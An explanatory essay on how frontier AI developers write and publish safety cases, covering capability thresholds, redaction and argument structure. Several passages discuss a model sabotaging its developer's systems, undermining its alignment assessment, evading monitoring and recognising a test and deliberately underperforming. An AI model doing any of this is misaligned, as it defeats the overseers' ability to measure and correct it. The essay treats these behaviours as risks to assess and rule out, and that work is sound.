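# Public safety cases for frontier AI: stating residual risk and validating mitigations

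## What a safety case is and why a developer would publish one

A safety case is a document that argues, step by step and from evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, offshore platforms, railways and military equipment, usually because someone who can refuse permission wants to review one first. Since about 2024, developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and researchers around them have been trying to adapt the method. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still describes that debate as nascent, and defines safety cases as "defensible" arguments, which assumes that someone will challenge them. A redacted public safety case is the version that a developer publishes after cutting or summarising some passages for stated reasons.

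### The four parts

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define "safe enough", often as a ceiling on the probability of a given harm. The arguments break each objective into smaller claims that together imply it, and explain why the evidence supports those claims. The evidence consists of observable facts, such as test results, mathematical models, expert judgements and records of procedures. The scope sets out the conditions under which the safety case holds. A safety case starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to convince the reader otherwise.

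Suppose a waterworks keeps two drums of chlorine gas in a building near some houses. Its objective might be to keep the yearly chance of a leak killing a resident below one in a million. The argument could be that the drums hold and, although a hose occasionally bursts, a detector then shuts the valve within ten seconds, and the gas that escapes thins out before it reaches the nearest garden. As evidence for these steps, the operator attaches inspection certificates for the drums, failure records for that make of hose, timed trials of the valve and a calculation of how the gas spreads on a still night. The scope is these two drums, this building, this valve and the existing houses. If the operator adds a third drum, or the council approves a nursery next door, the case no longer holds and the operator has to revise it.

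A mitigation is any measure that lowers the probability or size of a harm, such as the shut-off valve at the waterworks. Validation means testing a mitigation in the configuration in use, against a pass level set beforehand, to find out whether it works as described in the safety case. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the mitigations in place. For the waterworks, this is mostly the chance that a hose bursts on a day when the valve sticks. Redaction means removing material before publication, such as the diagram that shows how to disable the valve.

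Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an AI model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is that the model's yearly chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million. The argument is that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because its abilities fall short of certain red lines. The evidence comes from capability tests and from reports by outside red-teamers, who try to make the system fail. The scope allows for a year of better prompting and tooling and for some further training. If improvements exceed that allowance, the developer must write a new case. The paper offers the sketch as an illustration and does not claim that such a case would be sound.

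Scope is the hardest part of a safety case to adapt to frontier AI. The chlorine stays in one building and has one use, whereas developers usually release a frontier model for open-ended use by very large numbers of people. Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody can individually assess every way such a model might go wrong. They expect developers may have to narrow the scope as models improve, writing cases for particular applications instead of for general release.

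### From rulebooks to arguments

Companies in the energy, petrochemical and transport industries used to show that a plant was safe by showing that it followed specific design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to question this approach. According to Buhl and colleagues, critics objected that the rules gave companies little reason to think comprehensively about the dangers of their own systems.

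The best-known turning point for safety cases in Britain was the Piper Alpha disaster of July 1988, when explosions and fire destroyed a North Sea oil platform and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended in 1990 that operators submit a safety case for each installation, and regulations in 1992 made this a requirement. Today, regulators of nuclear power, petrochemical installations and railways must also approve a safety case before they license an operator to build or run a facility. Nuclear regulators commonly comment on early drafts. Aerospace companies also use safety cases internally to inform large decisions and manage risk over a system's life, and the UK Ministry of Defence requires one for every piece of equipment it buys.

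A company that has passed a fixed list of tests can report what it did, but a safety case must also explain why that was enough. It must conclude that the risk is acceptable, which is a different claim from "we tested the model with the best available techniques" (a claim about process) or "the design meets the standard" (a claim about the product). A fixed list can also omit a hazard, as when the waterworks valve could pass every inspection on a list that doesn't cover the risk to the nursery.

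This flexibility makes safety cases harder for the public to check. Rules are typically public, clear-cut and short enough for outsiders to see whether a company followed them, whereas a safety case may be long, technical and partly secret, and someone has to judge whether it is good enough. Buhl and colleagues still conclude that the method suits frontier AI, because the technology changes faster than regulators can write rules and a handful of well-funded developers hold most of the knowledge. They would add specific rules for risks that experts understand better. They base their conclusion more on reasoning and practitioners' opinions than on outcomes, and they acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work and that critics accuse safety cases of giving false assurance.

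A nuclear operator writes its safety case for an inspector who can withhold a licence. No licensing regime of that kind applied to the AI documents discussed below, so any outside pressure on them has to come from the people who read them.

### What the UK institute wants them for

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) researches safety cases. In setting out its plans in 2024, it reasoned that capability tests were enough to rule out the worst outcomes, such as irreversible loss of human control, because the models of that time lacked the abilities needed to cause them. Much more capable models would need a different argument. AISI expected that argument to draw on experiments, mathematical arguments, facts about the company and the people using the model, and the failure of a well-motivated red team to break the safeguards. Since developers take different approaches, each could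 build a case to fit its own system.

Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a later post from the same institute, describe a safety case as a precise claim about what "safe" means, some evidence, and an argument linking the two. In the process they imagine, the writer sends the case to a red team, which either rejects it with comments or passes it to a decision-maker, who can also reject it. A developer might use such a case to check that an upcoming model meets the developer's published commitments. If someone posts a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) on social media, an incident team might consult the existing case to see whether it already allowed for the jailbreak or whether the safeguards need work.

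Buhl, Hilton and colleagues think safety cases are probably most useful at present for decisions inside companies, but can imagine developers publishing them "in some format" in the future. They say nobody yet knows how to write a robust argument that a frontier system is safe, so full and correct safety cases are not yet possible. Open questions include how to word the top-level claim, how to quantify confidence in an argument, and how far test results generalise. AISI therefore writes sketches, which are best guesses at the argument for a particular system, in enough detail for other people to find flaws.

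### Frameworks, cards, reports and cases

AI developers publish several kinds of safety document, and a reader who takes one for another will look for the wrong things in it.

| Document | What it covers | When it appears | What the reader should find in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | All of a developer's frontier models | As a standing policy, with occasional revisions | Which risks the developer tracks, where its thresholds lie, what it does when a model reaches them |
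| System card | One new model | With the release | Capabilities, test results, safeguards |
| Risk report | All the developer's models and mitigations together | Every three to six months, in Anthropic's plan | How much risk the developer thinks it is creating |
| Safety case | One system in one stated setting | Before a major decision, with updates afterwards | Why the developer thinks the system is safe enough |

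A safety framework is mostly a set of promises. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that the policies set conditions for halting development or deployment if mitigations prove insufficient, and specify when evaluations should take place. OpenAI, for example, uses its *Preparedness Framework* to choose which capabilities to track and to define the levels at which they meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm. Some frameworks promise something close to a safety case later on. AISI noted in 2024 that Google DeepMind's second level of deployment mitigation was a "safety case with red team validation". Anthropic's policy called for an "affirmative case". According to the wording quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), this case identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains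 how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels.

Buhl and colleagues insist that a developer can keep every promise in its framework and still have no safety case. The developer would also have to justify the framework itself, by explaining why a model below the chosen thresholds is safe to deploy in the chosen way. A system card may contain excellent evidence but lacks the same justification, because a table of test scores doesn't show how high a score would have been too high.

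Anthropic's risk reports come closest to a public safety case. The *Risk Report* of February 2026, the first under Anthropic's current policy, lists what it adds to the company's system cards: an account of the mitigations as well as the models, coverage of every model including those run only internally, and an overall verdict on each category of risk. The chapter on sabotage, where a model with access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions, makes four claims about Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model. The first is that experience with earlier models and with training gives Anthropic its starting expectations. The others are that Anthropic's alignment assessment found no dangerous, coherent goals in the model, that the model was not able to undermine that assessment, and that its capacity for hidden reasoning and for long autonomous tasks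 was limited. After examining eight specific pathways to harm, Anthropic rates the risk "very low but not negligible".

In Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026, the corresponding chapter has a section headed "Claims and core argument" and eight numbered claims. The third is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support it, each more weakly worded ("unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely"). The seventh is that the threat modelling is sufficient, meaning that Anthropic has not overlooked an important route to disaster. That claim is awkward to defend in public, and a checklist would not require a company to make it. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a walk-through on the forum LessWrong, also covers the sub-claims of the sub-claims.

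These reports have the arguments and evidence of a safety case but are weaker on objectives. The February report concludes in its summary that the risks are low and that Anthropic's continued work passes "a societal cost-benefit test", because it keeps the company in a position to do beneficial things. That is a different conclusion from "this system is safe enough for this use", and the report doesn't state what level of risk would have changed Anthropic's answer. A risk report also covers a whole company's activities, while a safety case covers one system in one setting.

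OpenAI took up the term later, in guidelines for reinforcement-learning runs, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. In those guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" that it was building towards. It admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because unexpected complexity emerges at each new level of capability. The Indian Express, in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, pointed out that the guidelines did not cover deployment. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted whether they would be enough but thought that full implementation would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice. Seven weeks after the guidelines appeared, OpenAI listed safety cases in *Managing frontier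 AI risk* (2026) among the processes it had introduced, though introducing an internal process does not amount to publishing its output.

### Who reads the public version

A developer can get much of the benefit of a safety case without publishing it. Writing the argument down exposes gaps in it and makes it easier to see which conclusions fail if one safeguard stops working. Publication adds readers who do not work for the developer and have no stake in its launch date. It can also earn trust, which Buhl and colleagues list as one reason for companies to write safety cases. Legal pressure has also begun to give developers a reason to publish. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to explain how its practices fit California's transparency act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

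Customers, especially firms that build products on a model, need to know what the safety case covers. A firm might retrain the model on its own data or give it access to tools that the developer never tested. If the safety case doesn't cover the resulting product, the firm has risks of its own to deal with.

Governments need claims that they can hold developers to, in a form that lets officials compare companies. They can also learn from safety cases. Buhl and colleagues suggest that governments could require developers to submit safety cases before regulators have any power to block a release, so that regulators gain practice in reading them and learn what the best developers do.

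Researchers need to know which version of the model the developer tested, which safeguards were switched on, how hard the testers tried, and what result would have counted as failure. Without these details of the method, they can only accept or reject the conclusion as a whole, because they can't repeat a test or say exactly which step they reject.

A safety case also matters to the public. People exposed to the risk of an engineered epidemic did not sign a contract with an AI company, and most will never read the document, though journalists and campaigners may read it for them. They need the objective stated in ordinary words: what could happen, how likely the developer thinks it is, and who decided that this was acceptable. They should also check whether the verdict is about marginal or absolute risk. Anthropic undertakes to assess both the marginal risk, which its systems add to what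 other developers' systems already pose, and the absolute risk that would exist if all developers had similar models and practices. If five companies sell equally dangerous models, each can truthfully report a low marginal risk even though the public is exposed to the total risk from all five.

### Evidence that helps the wrong reader

The evidence that would best persuade these readers is often the most dangerous to publish. Suppose a developer claims that its classifier, a separate model that reads requests and blocks the dangerous ones, stops people from getting help with biological weapons. The most convincing evidence would be a full list of the questions testers asked and the tricks they tried, including the few that worked, but an attacker could use that list as instructions. A precise account of what the company's internal monitoring catches would also reveal what it misses. Other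 parts of the safety case would not help attackers but would show competitors how the company trains its models.

Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* states that the company redacted text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, and text that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. The two kinds of redaction deserve different treatment from readers, because the first makes the public somewhat safer, while the second benefits the company, which also weighs the public benefit. Anthropic partly addressed this by showing the full text to an internal stress-testing team and to METR, and asking both whether the redactions were appropriate. In the February 2026 report, the table of contents lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]", so readers can see that it is missing but not what it was about.

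The problem is worse when the missing material is central to the conclusion. In autumn 2026 METR published an investigation, based on deep access to company data, of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the redactions included some of the findings that most informed METR's view of the risk. Mowshowitz adds that the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which might show whether the acceleration will continue, was also missing. For the companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR worked from a private version of the August risk report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Readers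 with only the public version can follow that disagreement but cannot check all the evidence that would settle it.

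## Setting the threshold for severe risk

METR and Anthropic disagreed about a threshold, a level set in advance beyond which a developer needs stronger mitigations or a better argument. A developer can base the threshold on the size of a harm, its probability, or the model's capabilities. Most base it on capabilities, because those are the easiest of the three to test before release.

### Harm, risk and capability

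A harm threshold defines which outcomes are severe enough to count. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. Deciding whether to release a model also requires a limit on how likely such harm may be, because many useful technologies could conceivably cause 50 deaths.

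A risk threshold limits the size and probability of harm together, and older industries have many such thresholds. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite American aviation, where the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of killing a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. A threshold for AI might be that a model must not raise the likelihood of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

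Koessler and colleagues think companies should have risk thresholds. These tie a company's decisions to what society worries about, and make it harder for the company to decide after seeing the results that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But nobody can yet confidently estimate the chance that someone will use a given model to kill people, and a company that has to stay below a number has a reason to produce a low estimate. Somebody would also have to say openly how much harm is acceptable in exchange for the benefits of AI. The paper lists this as a drawback, though it could equally be an advantage.

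A company can test its model's capabilities more directly than it can estimate the risk they pose. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that it first set a risk threshold, use that to help identify which capabilities would push the risk over the limit, and then base its decisions mainly on thresholds for those capabilities. Until risk estimates improve, they would not let a risk threshold decide anything by itself. They regard regulators as the most legitimate people to set risk thresholds. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, is an even cruder proxy for risk, but it works as an early filter. The EU's AI Act uses it that way, with a threshold of 10^25 operations.

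OpenAI and Anthropic have set capability thresholds but largely skipped the earlier step of defining how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI promises to keep residual risk within "acceptable levels", but its section on accepting risk doesn't define them with a probability. Without one, an outsider can check whether a model is below the capability threshold, but not whether the threshold is set at the right level.

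### What counts as severe

California's SB 53, the transparency act that OpenAI wrote its framework to satisfy, sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The harm must also involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. OpenAI's wording mentions fatalities but not serious injuries. Injuries may still count, because OpenAI introduces the figure with the word "including", but the wording doesn't make this clear.

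New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with a threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments moved the law closer to California's. The EU's AI Act describes systemic risk by its effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and European law sets no casualty threshold. The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, so each company sets its own thresholds.

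The developers' own frameworks set higher thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses "catastrophic" in what Anthropic calls its plain meaning, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and leaves the statutory definitions to separate documents. For new kinds of biological weapon, Anthropic has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19. Because "catastrophic" can mean anything from 51 deaths to a pandemic, readers can't tell how severe a harm a safety case covers if it uses the word without a number.

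Some harms never get a threshold. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The same announcement moved persuasion out of the framework. Harmful manipulation then returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is partly meant to meet the EU code, but without tiers, because OpenAI considers its approach still exploratory. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz finds this odd. He understands the argument that such attacks are not catastrophic enough by themselves, but thinks Anthropic has to deal with them in practice.

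### The current capability thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two general levels. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open up unprecedented new ones. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers for most risks. For biological and chemical weapons, Tier 1 covers a model that offers little more than a search engine does, or gives experts minor help. The upper two tiers roughly correspond to High and Critical.

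Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The entries below come from the September 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework.

| Developer | Known chemical or biological weapons | New chemical or biological weapons | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tier 2: meaningful help for a novice to create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Tier 3: an expert could develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model, connected to equipment, completes the whole cycle for a regulated or new biological threat unaided | No separate tier; under loss of control, Tier 3 is a model that outdoes the most expert humans on most complex projects and can evade monitoring |
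| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and deploy, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe | The model can stand in for the scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit | The model could replace the whole research staff, or the pace of AI progress doubles because of automation |
| Google DeepMind | Uplift for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | No separate level | AI progress accelerates substantially beyond historical rates, or the model can do the work of any Google AI research team at comparable cost |

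The weapons columns differ more than they appear to. OpenAI's threshold depends on what an expert could do with the model, while Anthropic's depends on whether a team could succeed without that expert. Anthropic's example of a well-resourced team has millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates, but lacks specialists of whom there are perhaps hundreds in the world. The model would have to enable that team to get from design through testing to dissemination. A model that helped one of those specialists design something new, but couldn't get a team through the whole process without one, might therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

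For cyberattacks, OpenAI places a model in Tier 2 if it removes the bottlenecks small groups face, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model reaches Tier 3 if, when given tools, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help.

Anthropic also has a threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. A model reaches it when people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. This threshold depends on where the model is used as well as its capabilities, so a developer could cross it by changing access permissions.

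### From a harm to a test score

Koessler and colleagues describe a risk model as a map of how risk factors lead to harm. A company traces these paths to find the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. The figures in the following example are invented.

Suppose the harm is an outbreak that kills more than 50 people, and the scenario is a person with some college biology who keeps failing to grow a known pathogen in the lab. He needs someone to tell him why it isn't working. The model ability that matters is therefore troubleshooting, which means giving accurate and specific advice that a non-specialist would struggle to find online. OpenAI gives nearly this description as its example for Tier 2.

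The developer needs a test that stands in for the dangerous ability, say 200 questions about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. The developer asks people who have done such work what score would worry them, and they settle on 80%. It then sets its alert threshold at 65%, which leaves a safety margin of 15 points.

Developers leave a margin because a test can underestimate what a model can do. The testers may not have found the best way to question the model, and people outside may later build tools that get more out of it. OpenAI therefore treats a one-time test result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities. The size of the margin is harder to justify. Anthropic's first policy, published in 2023, included a sixfold buffer. In 2024 Anthropic replaced it with informal estimates of how further progress would affect the scores, explaining that the science of evaluation was not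 mature enough to determine the right margin precisely.

A threshold score is meaningful only if every step in the reasoning behind it is sound. If a would-be attacker's main obstacle is obtaining the pathogen, even a perfect score on troubleshooting changes the risk little. The threshold will also be wrong if the specialists' estimates were wrong, however carefully the developer ran the test. Readers therefore need to see all the steps, but developers seldom publish them. OpenAI describes capabilities in some detail and says that it sets the relevant performance levels in advance, but it does not list those levels next to its capability tiers.

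### Help compared with what?

Uplift depends on the baseline the developer chooses. OpenAI measures biological uplift against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were in general use. Anthropic also fixes a date for its threshold on new weapons, but its example is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Any help those models could already give would count as uplift under OpenAI's baseline but not under Anthropic's.

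Suppose that 2 in 100 novices could complete a dangerous procedure with the tools available in 2021, 10 could with the models now on sale, and 12 could with a new model. The new model's uplift is ten percentage points measured from 2021, but only two measured from the current market. A developer that always used the current market as its baseline could release a model with two points of uplift every few months and never cross a five-point threshold, even as the number of novices able to complete the procedure kept rising.

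A fixed date prevents this but makes the experiment artificial, because measuring uplift from 2021 directly requires a comparison group that works without AI assistants, which fewer and fewer people do. The result also doesn't show whether withholding this particular model would protect anyone, because that depends on the model's marginal risk. A safety case can report both uplift from 2021 and marginal risk. If it reports only one, readers need to know which, since the smaller figure will usually suit the developer.

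### When nobody can rule it out

OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. It presents this as an example of the caution it has applied, not as a rule it will always follow.

If a model fails at easy versions of a task, it probably can't do the hard version, so a low score can rule out a dangerous ability. But the test is only a proxy for the real task, so passing it doesn't prove that the model has the ability. The evidence is inconclusive across a wide range between "clearly below" and "clearly above" the threshold, and somebody has to decide how to treat a model that falls in that range. Treating it as above the threshold puts the burden of proof on the developer, in keeping with a safety case's starting presumption that the system is unsafe.

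Anthropic adopted a version of the "cannot rule out" rule in 2024, when it dropped prespecified evaluations and required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. It now says it will consider its automated-research threshold met "if we determine that" certain conditions hold. This change of burden matters when the evidence is close, as it was when METR called a crossing by mid-July plausible. Zinner notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the crossing had not happened. Under a strict "cannot rule out" rule, the threshold would have been treated as met because a crossing was plausible.

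Under this rule, readers can no longer tell from "treated as High" whether the developer found a dangerous ability or merely failed to rule one out. A public safety case should specify which, because readers may otherwise discount the next announcement as another precaution.

### Anthropic's test for automated research

Anthropic's automated-research threshold shows how a company can turn a sentence in a policy into a number. One of the two ways a company can meet the threshold is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. For evidence on this, Anthropic uses CoBench, a test made from technical problems its staff have already solved. The score is the share of problems whose root cause the model can diagnose.

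According to Mowshowitz, the August 2026 risk report puts the score for a model that could fully replace the research staff at 85%. "Model 2", an internal model that Anthropic has no plan to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026), scored 62.8%. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and the earlier Mythos Preview scored 54.8%.

The score covers only the harder problems, because Anthropic first removed those that Mythos Preview solves reliably, so the remaining 22 points don't show how close the model is to doing research work as a whole. Finding the cause of a fault is also only one part of a researcher's job, and the test uses problems that someone has already solved, while a researcher can't count on a problem being solvable. The filter should have put Mythos Preview at a disadvantage, yet it beat its successor by 4.5 points. Differences of that size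 may be noise, or the test may measure something narrower than it appears to. The 85% threshold is a judgement about how a score relates to a job, so readers need the reasons for it as much as the scores.

The second way to meet the threshold is "dramatic acceleration", meaning that the pace of AI progress doubles. In Anthropic's example, an ordinary year brings three times as much computing power for training and algorithms that are three times as efficient, a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). Two such years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the pace has doubled when that gain takes only one year.

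Several conditions apply:

- Anthropic must observe or expect the doubling.
- The new pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
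- Continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because it does not necessarily double the pace of progress. METR's investigation in autumn 2026 shows how much the two can differ. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, reports that staff with access to the most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR estimated from benchmark scores since October 2025 that the pace of progress was 1.9 times the earlier rate.

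Anthropic regards the doubling as an early warning. It most fears that automated research will compound until a single year brings an effective scale-up of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold, according to the passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the August report. The gap between a doubling and that scale-up is a kind of safety margin, though nobody knows how long it would take to get from one to the other.

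### Saturated tests

A test saturates when models score so well that it no longer registers improvement. In August, Anthropic said its clearest evaluations of research ability had saturated. It still judged that its research was moving less than twice as fast as it would without AI, but lowered its confidence in that judgement, according to a report carried by Webull. A developer near a threshold needs to know how much better its next model is, and a saturated test can't show that.

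Developers then turn to softer evidence, such as surveys of their own staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined the February 2026 risk report, cited earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys. METR also thought the argument missed the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially well before it automated the whole job. The 12-fold figure from Anthropic's staff has the same calibration problem, since it came from interviews and informal polls on the company's chat system. It is double what staff had reported a few months earlier, which is probably meaningful, but a threshold needs a more reliable measure.

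### Vague wording

When a threshold relies on words such as "significantly", "serious potential" and "dramatic", people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether it has been crossed. A numerical threshold doesn't fully solve this problem. The threshold for acceleration is a factor of two, and the August report put the factor below that. Zinner notes that METR calculated that figures in the unredacted version implied 1.97. METR later estimated 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes values on both sides of the threshold.

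Verdicts that autumn varied accordingly. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, read her colleagues' investigation, published on 5 November, alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company appeared to have crossed the line already. The same day, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In his statement, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report in the coming weeks on where Anthropic stood against its policy.

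On 10 November, in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock-market flotation, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". One day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

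Allowing for expectations makes sense because the research behind faster progress is months old by the time a benchmark shows it, so a threshold that required proof would always be triggered late. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Zinner found nothing in the filing about which future models Anthropic had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected and when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't share because of Anthropic's redactions.

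### Thresholds that move

The August risk report applied thresholds that Anthropic had reworded earlier in the year. According to the policy's changelog, Anthropic revised the wording for automated research on 2 April and 8 July, and for new chemical and biological weapons on 26 May.

Anthropic explains that it made the July revision after staff asked whether the threshold would be crossed if AI was making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been, but overall progress stayed constant or slowed. Anthropic decided that it would not, because whatever was slowing progress might continue to cancel out the help from AI. It wants the threshold to mark the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize". The argument is reasonable, but it means that a company could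 come to depend on AI for most of its progress and stay below the threshold, provided everything else was slowing down.

The May revision had larger consequences. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors to produce new weapons, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to the August report, Anthropic's models may provide significant uplift to the relevant actors but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, it would have been hard to acknowledge that possible uplift and still conclude that the threshold was "not crossed". The only explanation in the changelog is that the revision will "better track the threat model of concern".

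Mowshowitz accepts that replacing the scarce expert is a reasonable main scenario, but worries about looking only at that path when there may be others. His broader complaint is that companies were originally supposed to agree in advance on what they would do if a given event happened, but he now expects a company to change the line if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He wants developers to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, because people in a hurry to release a product will always find reasons why it shouldn't.

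He accepts that thresholds may sometimes move, because he thinks a company that could never relax a rule would never dare to write a strict one. Anthropic has had good reason to change a threshold before. In 2024 it downgraded its threshold for autonomous replication to a checkpoint, after concluding that the abilities it had first specified did not call for the stronger safeguards.

In November, four months after rewriting its thresholds, Anthropic announced that it had met the one for automated research, which suggests that it did not rewrite that threshold purely to stay under it. There is no comparable evidence for biological weapons, where Anthropic gave a one-line reason for a change that appears to have altered the result. While a revision is recent, a developer could address suspicion about its motives by publishing its verdict under both the old and new wording, with the evidence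 for each.

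## Building the argument from claims to evidence

The top claim in a safety case is either that the model is below a threshold, or that it is above the threshold but the developer's mitigations make it safe enough. No single test can establish a claim that broad, so the author has to split it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a particular result or record to prove it wrong.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

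Safety engineers usually draw the result as a tree. In the notation known as claims-arguments-evidence, each claim sits above smaller claims or evidence, and an argument between them explains why those are enough. Here is an example with invented figures, built on the 200 laboratory questions and the 65% alert threshold described earlier:

- Top claim: selling access to this model will not meaningfully help a novice cause an outbreak that kills more than 50 people.
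- Argument: a novice could get help from the chat product, from a retrained copy of the model or from stolen model files. If none of these would help enough, the top claim holds.
  - Claim A: the model in the chat product can't troubleshoot a failed procedure well enough to matter.
    - Argument: specialists said a score of 80% would worry them, and the model is well below that.
    - Evidence: the model answered 96 of the 200 questions correctly (48%).
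  - Claim B: a novice can't give the model that ability by retraining it.
    - Argument: the developer's testers had more skill and money than a novice, and they failed.
    - Evidence: the best of five retrained copies scored 57%.
  - Claim C: a novice can't obtain the model files.
    - Argument: a professional team is a stronger attacker than a novice, and it failed.
    - Evidence: a security firm's report on its attempted break-in.

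Authors tend to leave out the argument connecting a claim to its evidence, because the connection seems obvious. Feakins and colleagues found this mistake in a published template for arguing that a model can't carry out cyberattacks. The template linked the claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly to the evidence, so a reader who doubted the claim had no reasoning to examine.

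The first split also needs an argument. If a cloud company also resells the model, Claims A, B and C could all be true while the top claim is false.

Many engineers instead use Goal Structuring Notation, in which claims are called "goals", arguments "strategies" and evidence "solutions". Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this form.

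### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason why the step from evidence to claim could fail. The author should list each one beside the step it threatens, together with an answer. The example has at least three:

| Step | Defeater | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| From a score of 48% to "can't troubleshoot" | The model recognised the test and held back | Testers trained a copy to try as hard as it could, and it scored 51% |
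| From the specialists' 80% to "well enough to matter" | Novices may succeed with advice that specialists consider poor | None yet, so the developer lowers its confidence in Claim A until it has run a trial with novices |
| From the failed break-in to "can't obtain the files" | A government steals the files and somebody posts them online | The developer narrows Claim C to theft by novices and assesses other theft separately |

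Only the first answer removes the defeater. The other two leave some doubt, which the developer has to include in its estimate of residual risk. If the developer writes them down, it will also know what to recheck later. For example, if the files leak, it will know at once that it can no longer rely on Claim C for protection.

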